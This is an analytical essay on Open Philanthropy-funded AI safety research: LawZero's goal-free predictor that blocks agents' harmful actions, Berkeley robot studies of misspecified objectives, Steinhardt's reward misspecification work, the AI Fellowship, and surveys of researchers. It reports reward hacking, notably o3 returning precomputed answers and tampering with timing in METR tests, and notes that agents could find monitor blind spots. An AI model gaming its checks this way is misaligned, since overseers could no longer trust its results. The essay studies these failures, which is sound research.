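In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with 15 researchers. Waters (2025), in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reported that it had raised nearly $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That would mean spending about $20 million a year, more than 30 times the annual rate of the 2017 grant, though Open Philanthropy's share of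 the donations is not public.

LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls "Scientist AI", a system that understands the world but does not pursue goals in it. It starts from the idea that scientific theories describe how things are, not how they ought to be. Its researchers want to train a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given everything in its data. The data would distinguish claims from facts, so "the company says the bridge is safe" would not count as "the bridge is safe". Such a system could predict an agent's actions and their consequences without aiming for any particular outcome.

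One use of the predictor would be to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability is above a set limit. Russell's group wanted to make the agent itself uncertain about its goal, whereas Bengio would leave the agent unchanged and have a system without goals check its actions.

The limit is hard to choose. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guard allows any action with up to a 0.1% chance of harm, as many as ten harmful actions a day could get through on average. A capable agent might also find actions that the predictor wrongly considers safe, much as the attacker found a blind spot in the Go programs. A predictor without goals can still be dangerous, since someone could ask it what a skilled criminal would do next and then do it. LawZero's researchers have a formal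 argument that the predictor can be honest without being an agent, but the argument does not cover what people do with its predictions.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and testing the main parts of Scientist AI at scale. The system was still in development then, so it is too early to say whether a predictor of this kind can keep up with the agents it is supposed to guard.

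## Berkeley, 2017: Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan's robot experiments

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to UC Berkeley, totalling $1,450,016, for a four-year project on AI safety led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Levine, who had joined the faculty in autumn 2016, worked on robots that learn by trial and error. Dragan studied how robots and people affect each other, and was already an investigator at Russell's centre. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the project, with help from four graduate students. The gifts averaged $362,504 a year, slightly more than Liang's grant at Stanford did.

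The researchers could change direction, as at Stanford and in Montreal. But Open Philanthropy also published their proposal, so readers can compare the plan with the papers that followed.

### The argument for real robots

In *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan thought it plausible that the number of ways to misread or abuse a simple objective grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. If so, experiments in simple environments would miss most of the possible failures.

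Suppose a robot's reward function gives it one point for putting a cup on a shelf and depends on nothing else. If the room contains three other objects, and the robot can leave each one standing or knock it over, the task can end in 2³, or 8, ways. With 20 other objects, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible endings. The robot gets its point in all of them, but only one leaves every object standing.

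This count does not show how often a robot would misbehave. A robot usually gains nothing by knocking over a vase, so it has no reason to do it on purpose. Cases where the damage makes the task easier are more worrying, and the proposal did not include an estimate of how quickly their number grows. Levine and Dragan wanted to find this out by experiment, using robots that keep learning while they work. Such a robot may discover a shortcut only after months of practice.

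They asked four questions:

- How far can current and near-future algorithms abuse or misinterpret simple instructions in the real world?
- What problems arise that the AI safety literature has not identified?
- How well do existing remedies work, such as estimating uncertainty and inverse reinforcement learning, and what new methods would help people oversee these robots?
- Are the failures obvious or hidden, and are there simple signs that would reveal them?

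### The planned tests

Levine and Dragan planned to start with tasks in which the objective was likely to be misspecified. They might ask a robot to grasp a fragile object, or to deliver a container of liquid that would be easier to carry empty. For example, a robot might earn 100 points for delivering a jug of water and lose one for every second it takes. Carrying the full jug carefully for 60 seconds would earn 40 points. Pouring out the water in 5 seconds and crossing the room in 20 would earn 75, but the delivery would be useless. Emptying the jug would be reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

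The researchers hoped to follow with larger studies, observing robots that ran continuously in the real world, possibly among people. These studies could reveal failures that nobody had thought to set up in the laboratory.

They also wanted to study how a robot's own experience can bias it. In one of Levine's earlier experiments, a robot that practised grasping many objects came to overwhelmingly prefer rubber erasers, because it had found early on a good way to pick them up. A robot that chooses what to practise can reinforce such a habit, since each eraser it picks up gives it more experience with erasers and none with anything else. Another part of the proposal concerned how robots respond when people correct them.

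Levine and Dragan accepted that future AI systems might differ dramatically from the robots in their laboratory, but argued that the methods for running safety experiments would remain useful even if the particular findings did not. Their argument is easier to defend than the assumption behind Liang's grant, that safeguards developed for small systems would carry over to advanced AI. But even good experimental methods are less useful if nobody applies them to advanced systems.

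### A robot that notices its own misunderstanding

The clearest published results came from Dragan's laboratory. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that learns what people want from how they push it. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body and also lowers it slightly. If the robot takes into account its height above the table but not its distance from people, it will infer that she wants it closer to the table.

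The researchers' remedy relies on the fact that people avoid unnecessary effort. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore compares her push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knows about. It then calculates

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where ‖u‖² measures the effort of a push and k is the number of joints she can push, here seven. If the gentlest push has an effort of 10 and hers has an effort of 12, β is 7/4, or 1.75, and her push was probably about something the robot knows. If hers has an effort of 80, β is 7/140, or 0.05, and she probably wanted something else. The less relevant the push seems, the less the robot learns from it.

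To test the idea, the researchers asked twelve people to push a real robot arm carrying a cup, changing its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn wrong conclusions. In a further study, people corrected the robot while it was learning, and the method reduced this unintended learning.

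This is a physical version of the problem that Milli and colleagues had studied in simulation, where a robot with an incomplete model misreads a sensible order. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to robots that learn by watching a whole demonstration. They also acknowledged the basic weakness that a robot may find a tolerable explanation for a person's behaviour among the objectives it knows and treat the mismatch as human clumsiness. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more objectives, because one of them will nearly always fit a single push. Only many more corrections can then reveal the mistake.

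Both papers acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy, as does *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (2018), another paper on robots that learn from corrections. The US Air Force's research office also supported this work. The acknowledgements do not identify the specific Open Philanthropy grant, and Dragan's laboratory could also have received money through Russell's centre. The papers therefore show that Open Philanthropy helped fund research on misspecified objectives, but not that the money came from the 2017 gifts.

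### Players who misjudged gravity

Siddharth Reddy wrote two other studies with Levine and Dragan while the project was under way. Both fit the proposal's plan to improve the remedies but credit different funders.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people understand how their actions affect the world. If a driver skids on ice, a machine that makes this assumption may infer that she wanted to skid. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine tried to infer people's beliefs about the world from their actions.

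Their method assumes that people usually choose actions that would work well if their beliefs were true. A person takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the value she expects from the action. If she expects a value of 2 from firing an engine and 1 from drifting, she will fire it about 2.7 times as often as she drifts. Her expectations depend on her beliefs about physics, so a player who often drifts when she should brake probably thinks gravity is weaker than it is. The machine searches for the beliefs that make her observed actions most likely.

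This works only with an accurate estimate of what the person is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that one cannot distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes using behaviour alone. Reddy and colleagues avoided the problem by first watching people do tasks with known goals, then using what they learned about those people's beliefs to interpret other behaviour.

Twelve people played *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They played 45 rounds with help from the machine and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. Without help, the players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit a slower version of the game. The machine used this version to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

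With this help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. They also switched between engines more quickly, making 84 actions a minute instead of 18. When they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the craft had carried out their intended actions, the average rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study compared it only with no help, so any system that slowed the game down might have produced some of the improvement.

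The paper acknowledges a Berkeley fellowship, the National Science Foundation, the Air Force and two industry-linked sources, but not Open Philanthropy.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

The second study addressed reward hacking directly. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine that shows its user imagined behaviour, which the user labels good, unsafe or neutral. The user can thus correct the machine's learned objective before the machine acts on it.

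The machine first explored at random to learn to predict the effects of its actions. It then generated four kinds of examples: behaviour with an uncertain reward, behaviour with a high predicted reward, behaviour with a low predicted reward, and behaviour unlike any it had already shown the user. The high-reward examples can expose reward hacking, because the user may see that the behaviour is useless despite its high predicted reward. In the jug example, the user could reject an imagined delivery of an empty jug before the robot poured out any water.

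In one test, the machine had to reach a goal on a small map without entering a trap. It trained in the lower left corner, far from the trap, but the final test started in the upper right corner, close to it. At first the machine's training data showed only that positions farther up and to the right were better, so it wrongly predicted high rewards beyond the goal. The user corrected this by labelling those positions neutral. The machine eventually recognised every unsafe position and never entered the trap in the final test. Machines that could ask only about behaviour they had tried during training did not learn to recognise any unsafe position, and 75% of their attempts failed.

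The researchers had designed this map so that ordinary training would miss the trap. When conditions in the final test matched those in training, the new method did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. The "users" were programs that always answered correctly. A real person might not be able to judge a long plan, such as how to run a city's buses for a year.

The method also needs a good model of the world, which is hard to learn in the complex surroundings where Levine and Dragan expected the most failures. If a robot cannot predict that a tipped jug will empty, it cannot show the user that shortcut in advance.

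Reddy did this work during an internship at DeepMind, and the paper acknowledges only a fellowship from NVIDIA. Open Philanthropy can't take credit for the work, though it was paying Reddy's two professors to study a similar subject.

### Planned experiments with no known results

It is unclear whether anyone carried out the test with the container of liquid, or let robots run for long periods in the real world to see what went wrong. These papers describe neither, and the grant page lists no results. The 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues mentions the fragile object only as an example of something a robot might not understand. The eraser robot does not seem to have led to a systematic study of such habits, although the two laboratories may have published relevant tests elsewhere.

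*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Levine supervised, also thanks Open Philanthropy for its support. It does not name the grant, and the money may have come from the fellowship for doctoral students.

The hardware probably limited what the professors could do, since a robot that can barely do simple tasks is unlikely to discover a clever way to cheat. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan recalled a magazine cover from her first year at Berkeley that seemed to show a robot pouring her coffee. The robot could not really do it, and the steam came from liquid nitrogen. She said robots' abilities were not growing very quickly, while virtual agents were becoming more and more capable.

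Researchers kept citing the work on corrections for longer. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites several papers on the subject from Dragan's lab, including the 2020 one by Bobu and colleagues.

### Reward hacking in language-model agents

The behaviour the proposal predicted has since appeared clearly in software. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on its tests. When o3 had to make a program run faster, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% at a larger and more varied set. METR thought o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see their scoring code.

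This supports Levine and Dragan's view that reward hacking depends on the environment as well as the objective. A computer system with files, timers and readable scoring code offers many more shortcuts than a table with a cup on it. The finding gives less support to their choice of robots, since researchers can now study the problem faster and more cheaply in software. Robots still matter for studying failures that involve physical damage, which researchers can't undo by restoring a backup.

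### The two professors' later work

Dragan spent one day a week for six years at the self-driving car company Waymo, where she had to think about how to write down an objective for a car. She later went to Google DeepMind to lead work on AI safety and alignment. She had already co-written the papers on assistance games, inverse reward design and the off switch before the 2017 gifts, so the gifts at most helped her continue working on the subject.

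Levine is a better test of whether such a grant can bring in a new person. He was not among the first investigators at Russell's centre, and the proposal described his earlier work as robot learning, with no safety papers. In 2024 he helped found Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it aimed to build general-purpose models that "could in principle control any robot to perform any task". On the podcast Automated, he discussed robots that improve through real-world use, which are similar to those he and Dragan proposed to study in 2017. Since the grant, he therefore seems to have worked mainly on making robots more capable, although he and Dragan also co-wrote the 2025 paper on assistants that empower their users.

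In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another grant for Dragan's laboratory. At $775,000, it was a little over half the size of the 2017 gifts. The grant page, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, describes the laboratory's purpose as enabling AI agents to work with and around people and to support them. Unlike the 2017 page, it does not include a research proposal.

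## The grants of 2018 and 2019: younger researchers and doctoral students

Until 2018 Open Philanthropy supported doctoral students mainly through their professors. Dewey was "quite bullish" about paying students directly, though he called the idea experimental because the organisation had never run a fellowship. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows in May 2018 and eight more a year later. In December 2019 it also gave a grant to Jacob Steinhardt, a new professor at Berkeley.

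A grant to Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar falls between the old approach and the new one. Abbeel was an established professor who was already a CHAI investigator. Tamar had been a postdoc at Berkeley and had moved to the Technion in Israel by May 2019.

### Abbeel and Tamar: plans that people can see

In November 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Berkeley for Abbeel and Tamar, totalling $1,145,000 over three years. Open Philanthropy said the money would pay doctoral students and summer undergraduates to study how generative models could make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. A generative model learns to produce new examples, such as pictures of cats, that resemble its training data.

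An ordinary image classifier learns only what separates its categories. One trained on cats and dogs has to divide 100% probability between them even when shown a teapot, and it may assign nearly all of it to "cat". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, proposed training a separate generative model for each category. To classify a picture, the program finds the most similar image each model can produce and chooses the category with the closest match.

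Suppose that real photographs of cats and dogs usually differ by about 10 points from the closest image that the model for that animal can make. If the teapot differs by 70 from the nearest cat and 75 from the nearest dog, the program can report that it recognises neither. This safeguard fails if one of the models can produce almost anything, because that model can also produce a close match for the teapot. And if the cat model never learned to draw long-haired cats, the program will reject a photograph of a real one.

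The same group also used generative models to make a robot's plans visible. *Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting* (Wang, Kurutach and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that first handles an object at random and records what happens. When someone then gives it a picture of the goal, it produces a series of images from the present scene to the goal. A person can look through these images before the robot moves.

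The planner builds on a model that Kurutach, Tamar, Russell and others had introduced in *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (2018). One network, the generator, takes two short lists of numbers, s and s′, with some random noise, and turns them into two images, o and o′. These should look like consecutive moments in the robot's recordings. A second network tries to distinguish the generated pairs from real ones. The generator learns by minimizing

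V − λ × I(s, s′; o, o′).

Here V is high when the second network correctly identifies the fake images, I measures how much the lists of numbers reveal about the images, and λ sets the weight of the I term. Without the I term, the generator could produce convincing images of ropes while the numbers had no useful relation to the rope's position. The model also keeps s′ close to s, so a path of small steps through the numbers becomes a series of images, each of which could follow the one before.

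The 2018 version planned by drawing a straight line through the numbers from start to goal. When the scene contained obstacles, the rope in these plans tended to pass through them. Wang and colleagues therefore used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to search for a way around. Another network learned which robot movement turns one image into the next.

In a simulated test, the robot had to push two blocks to given positions on a table. It had 30,000 examples of how the scene could change, but only 2,000 of them recorded the action responsible. It succeeded in 90% of 50 new tasks. A reinforcement learning program with the same 2,000 recorded actions succeeded in 14% when it worked from images. Its success rate rose to 76% when the researchers gave it the blocks' exact positions and a reward based on their true distance from the goal. It often failed by pushing blocks off the table.

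The results on a real rope were much weaker. When the researchers moved the obstacles between trials, only about 15% of the plans looked physically possible. In many of the others, the model misidentified the goal or the rope broke and rejoined somewhere else. The robot carried out about 20% of the plausible plans. Out of 100 plans, a person would reject about 85, and about 3 of the remaining 15 would work.

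Wang and colleagues considered the visible plans the most important part of the method, because an operator could stop an unsafe one in advance. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda whose authors included all three of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. Inspection can catch the 85 failures where the plan looked wrong, but not the other 12, where the plan looked right and the robot did not follow it. The pictures also don't show anything outside the frame, such as a person standing behind the robot's elbow.

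In *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning* (2020), Liu, Kurutach and colleagues improved the planning for unfamiliar scenes. Their program generates many possible images from one picture of the new obstacles, estimates how easily each image could lead to another, and looks for the shortest route through them. In simulation, it moved a block around a jointed obstacle in all 20 test tasks. The best competing method succeeded in 35%, even with extra information about the block's position.

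Five people also rated, from 0 to 1, whether each step in a sample of the plans was possible. The new method averaged 0.96 on the harder obstacle task. An older method scored 0 because its plans showed blocks jumping over walls or splitting in two. Using human ratings made sense, because a visible plan is useful only if people can tell whether it is good. But coloured blocks are easy to judge, and the study did not return to the real rope.

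Both planning papers appeared during the grant and fit its purpose, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* gives as "interpretable decision making with generative models", but this does not show that the grant paid for them. The group had published the basic ideas in 2017 and July 2018, before Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, so the money could at most have helped develop those ideas.

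### Jacob Steinhardt's group

Steinhardt's grant provided $1,111,000 over three years, or about $370,000 a year, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. He was new to the faculty, but Open Philanthropy already knew him. He had been one of Karnofsky's three main technical advisors in 2016, and he had worked with Liang on certified defences. Open Philanthropy therefore knew more about his judgement than it could learn about most professors from a proposal. It was also funding someone whose advice had helped to shape its programme, and it does not discuss that connection in its short description of the grant.

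The money was for students working on robustness, value learning, the aggregation of preferences and other areas of machine learning. Value learning means working out what people want, as in the Berkeley research on assistance games. Aggregation is the problem that remains when several people want different things. Suppose three neighbours vote on a shared garden:

- One prefers vegetables to flowers, and flowers to a lawn.
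- Another prefers flowers to a lawn, and a lawn to vegetables.
- The last prefers a lawn to vegetables, and vegetables to flowers.

Two of the three neighbours prefer vegetables to flowers, two prefer flowers to a lawn, and two prefer a lawn to vegetables. Whatever they plant, a majority would rather have something else. A machine with perfect information about each person's wishes would still need a rule for choosing, and somebody would have to justify that rule to the neighbour who lost.

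The group became best known for tests of what language models can do. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, led the work on the two main ones, MMLU and MATH. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MATH, from 2021, has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. Models did poorly on both tests when they appeared, and the best models solved fewer than one in ten of the MATH problems. Leading models now score so close to the maximum on both that the tests no longer usefully distinguish between them.

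Neither test measures safety, since a model can answer every law question correctly and still help someone commit fraud. Developers also used scores on these tests to advertise new models, which gave them another reason to make those models more capable. The case for such tests is that people who worry about advanced AI need to know how fast it is advancing, and a hard test with fixed questions lets them measure this. This defence is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a test written by someone with no interest in safety.

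*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt published in 2022, is much closer to alignment. They built simulations, trained agents in them on a flawed reward, called the proxy, and separately measured how well the agents did on the true goal. When they made the agents more capable, for example by using larger networks or training them for longer, the agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal.

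One simulation involved cars joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for a proxy, high average speed. Suppose 20 cars all travel at 60 km/h if two of them join from a side road, and the other 18 can travel at 80 km/h if those two are kept out. Blocking the two cars raises the average speed from 60 to (18 × 80 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 72 km/h, even though their drivers never arrive. A weak agent may not discover this strategy, but more capable agents in the study learned to keep cars from joining.

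Levine and Dragan had expected reward hacking to grow with the complexity of the environment. Pan and colleagues found that it can also grow with the ability of the agent, even when the environment and reward stay the same. In some simulations the true score fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain level of ability. A larger system may therefore behave differently from a small one that was tested and trained on the same reward. The researchers chose proxies that an agent could exploit, so their results cannot show how often ordinary designers make such mistakes.

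MMLU, MATH and the reward study all came out during the three years of the grant, but the timing alone is not enough to credit the grant with any of them. The two tests fit the grant's stated topics only under "other areas of machine learning".

Some members of the group later co-founded nonprofits outside the university. Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which does research and tries to bring more people into the field. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, which develops tools for examining what AI systems do and why. Open Philanthropy later gave another $100,000 for running Steinhardt's Berkeley laboratory, which it described as specialising in how to align machine learning systems.

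### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded students directly, so they did not have to work on the subject of a professor's grant. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, which gives an October 2019 deadline, lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, $10,000 for research expenses, and tuition and fees, until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship now accepting applications* (2020) reported that the following year's call was open to students in any country working on any topic within AI.

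According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, more than 180 people applied for the first class and fewer than 4% were selected. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* reports more than 175 applicants for eight places, an acceptance rate of under 5%. The staff looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. Fellows could decide for themselves which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

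The table shows where the fellows were studying, or about to start, and what interested them when they won the award.

| Class | Fellow | University | Research interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Stanford | Provably reliable and fair machine learning |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Oxford | Tools for inference and optimization |
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | ETH Zurich | Robots that learn safely |
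| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | MIT | How people acquire and understand language |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | Berkeley | Flexible problem-solving |
| 2018 | Noam Brown | Carnegie Mellon | Strategy in games with hidden information |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Oxford | Understanding the inside of neural networks |
| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Oxford | Scaling up neural networks |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | MIT | Robust and reliable learning |
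| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | MIT | Reliability, bias and privacy |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | Berkeley | Reliable algorithms and their effects on society |
| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | Berkeley | Learning from data that changes over time |
| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Stanford | Interpretability and conceptual reasoning |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Stanford | Language and safe collaboration with people |
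| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Berkeley | Learning what people value |

On a generous count, nine of the 15 were already interested in reliability, interpretability, safe behaviour or human values. Milli, who wrote the paper on when robots should obey, was the closest to alignment. Some of the others were working to make AI more capable. Brown had applied his research to Libratus, the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Gomez wanted to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters.

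Funding talented students who take the risks of AI seriously makes sense if they are likely to find useful work later, perhaps on a problem that nobody has noticed yet. It is a bigger gamble than funding a project, because applicants have a strong incentive to express an interest in the long-term effects of AI when $50,000 a year depends on it, and a fellow who lost that interest could carry on with ordinary machine learning.

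Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a count of how many fellows still work on safety. Among the fellows whose careers are clearest, Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and Milli went to Meta. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Research on Adversarial Examples* records a further $343,235 from Open Philanthropy in July 2022 for Raghunathan's research at Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy therefore supported her both as a student and as a professor, which is the path a field-builder hopes for.

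Brown joined OpenAI, where he worked on models that reason at length before answering, and Gomez co-founded Cohere, a company that sells language models. Both may have done some work on safety, but they are better known for making AI more capable or more widely used. Four careers are too few to judge the other eleven by. Janner thanked Open Philanthropy for its support in his 2023 thesis on generative models and decision-making, and that support most likely came from the fellowship. His subject was again a general method for planning and control.

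The programme grew after 2019 and then seems to have stopped. More than 380 people applied for the ten places in the 2020 class, about twice as many as before. Open Philanthropy chose four fellows in 2021 and eleven in 2022, the latest class listed in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The five classes had 40 fellows and cost an estimated $8.71 million, about one and a half times the first grant to CHAI.

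Open Philanthropy also made some small grants at Stanford. It gave $100,000 for machine learning security research by professor Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr, $6,771 for a conference workshop on computer security, and $6,500 for speakers' travel to an AI safety seminar led by Dorsa Sadigh, as Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* records. Open Philanthropy called the $100,000 gift "a small nudge" to the field, and by November 2023 Tramèr was an assistant professor, according to Longterm Wiki's *ETH Zurich Foundation (USA) — Machine Learning Research Support*.

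### The cost of supporting a student

Two of the professors' grants have a published number of students, which allows a rough comparison. The table divides each full award by the number of students it was meant to support. It also includes two scholarships that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2018 to early-career researchers outside the fellowship.

| Award | Students | Total | Length | Total per student |
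|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Stanford | About 3 | $1,337,600 | Four years | About $446,000 |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | 4 | $1,450,016 | Four years | About $363,000 |
| Fellowship, 2018 class | 7 | About $1,245,000 | Up to five years | About $178,000 |
| Fellowship, 2019 class | 8 | About $2,325,000 | Up to five years | About $291,000 |
| Scholarships, 2018 | 2 | About $159,000 | Two years | About $80,000 |

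The fellowship looks far cheaper in large part because of its length. Fellows who were already in their second or third year received fewer years of funding. This and tuition, which varies widely between universities, may also explain why the first class cost less per person than the second. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* put the cost of the first class at $1,135,000, which is $110,000 below the later estimate.

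It is fairer to compare the grants by year. Liang's came to about $111,000 per student per year, and Levine and Dragan's to about $91,000. Under the terms advertised in 2019, a fellow cost $50,000 plus tuition and fees. At a university that charged $30,000, the total would be $80,000, about 12% less than at Levine and Dragan's laboratories. The saving is small, and the professors' grants also came with about a fifth of each professor's research time, as well as supervision from someone who had agreed to work on the subject.

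The fellows' supervisors had made no such agreement. At least three of the 15 fellows, Raghunathan, Milli and Janner, studied under professors who already had Open Philanthropy grants, but the others might have had to look elsewhere for advice on AI safety. The gatherings could help, though meeting once or twice a year is a poor substitute for having a supervisor nearby.

It is also unclear how many of these students needed the money. They were at some of the best universities in the world, where departments and other funders normally pay for doctoral students in computer science. Liu already had a Microsoft fellowship, and Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind while he studied. By 2021, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it welcomed students who had funding from elsewhere but liked the programme's mission and community (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The fellowship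 could affect such students mainly by changing what they worked on or whom they met.

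## Whether AI safety became an accepted academic subject, and how far the grants explain it

In 2017 Dewey proposed judging Open Philanthropy's programme by the growth of the field, and the field has grown since. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe". In the same article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, calls safety research a "super, super hot topic". But growth alone doesn't show that the grants worked, because AI companies also set up safety teams in those years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

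### How much priority researchers give to safety

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. In the first survey, 35% answered "more" and 12% "much more", according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Another 41% chose "about the same", and 11% wanted less. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that 68% wanted safety to be prioritised more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that 70% of the 1,329 researchers who answered the question in 2023 wanted the same, little changed from 2022.

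AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. This time 72% of respondents wanted more safety research, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Chance could easily explain a two-point difference between samples of this size.

Nearly all of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT. Some of it may be due to wording, because the 2016 and 2021 surveys defined safety differently. AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in 2023 by giving some researchers an older definition and others a revised one. The average answers differed by only 0.03 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance (p = 0.564). This makes wording a less likely explanation for the rise within AI Impacts' own series, though the test compared only two definitions.

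The answers also depend on how much safety research people think already exists. Someone who wanted 500 researchers in the field would have answered "more" when there were 50 and "about the same" once there were 500. If researchers noticed the field growing and 70% of them still wanted more, the amount of research they wanted must have grown too.

Researchers can want more safety research without sharing Russell's worry about machines that escape human control. The 2023 survey's examples of safety research included formal verification and making algorithms easier to interpret, which many researchers would support for ordinary engineering reasons. In the same survey, about 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In December 2024, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern,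 but only 46% said this of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

Few researchers seem to dismiss the danger entirely. In 2024, the median researcher surveyed gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Researchers were split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

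AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. If all 1,580 people answered the question on safety research, the 72% represents about 1,140 researchers, or 6% of those invited. People who care about AI risk may be more likely to answer a long survey about it. The survey also probably under-represents the leading AI companies, because it sampled researchers who had published in six academic venues in 2023, and those companies now publish less there.

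### Posts, students and papers

The appointments of Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, and Krueger at Cambridge and then Montreal are stronger evidence of acceptance than survey answers, because a university that hires a professor may pay a salary for 30 years. Teaching has also changed, since the standard textbook by Russell and Norvig now covers uncertain objectives. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Stanford opened a Center for AI Safety in 2018.

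Student demand rose later and faster. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, increased about twentyfold over three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS is not a university, and some applicants may want a quicker route into the field than a doctorate. But Saphra says universities are "not hurting for students" either.

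Counts of safety papers are harder to interpret because there is no agreed definition of a safety paper. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which the field includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations describe their own work. Whether much of Percy Liang's work under the Stanford grant counts would depend on the definition. The experiment with waterbirds and landbirds, for example, would appear in a search for papers on robustness but not in one for papers on catastrophe. Counting everything a safety centre publishes would include too much, since some of CHAI's papers are ordinary computer science. A rising count can therefore reflect new research, new labels for existing kinds of research, or both.

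Some of the best-known grantees now help set the agenda for other researchers. Russell and Yoshua Bengio sat on the 14-member steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to it. People who attend a conference on AI safety have already accepted the subject, so the document is better evidence of the field's standing with governments and companies than of opinion in the average department.

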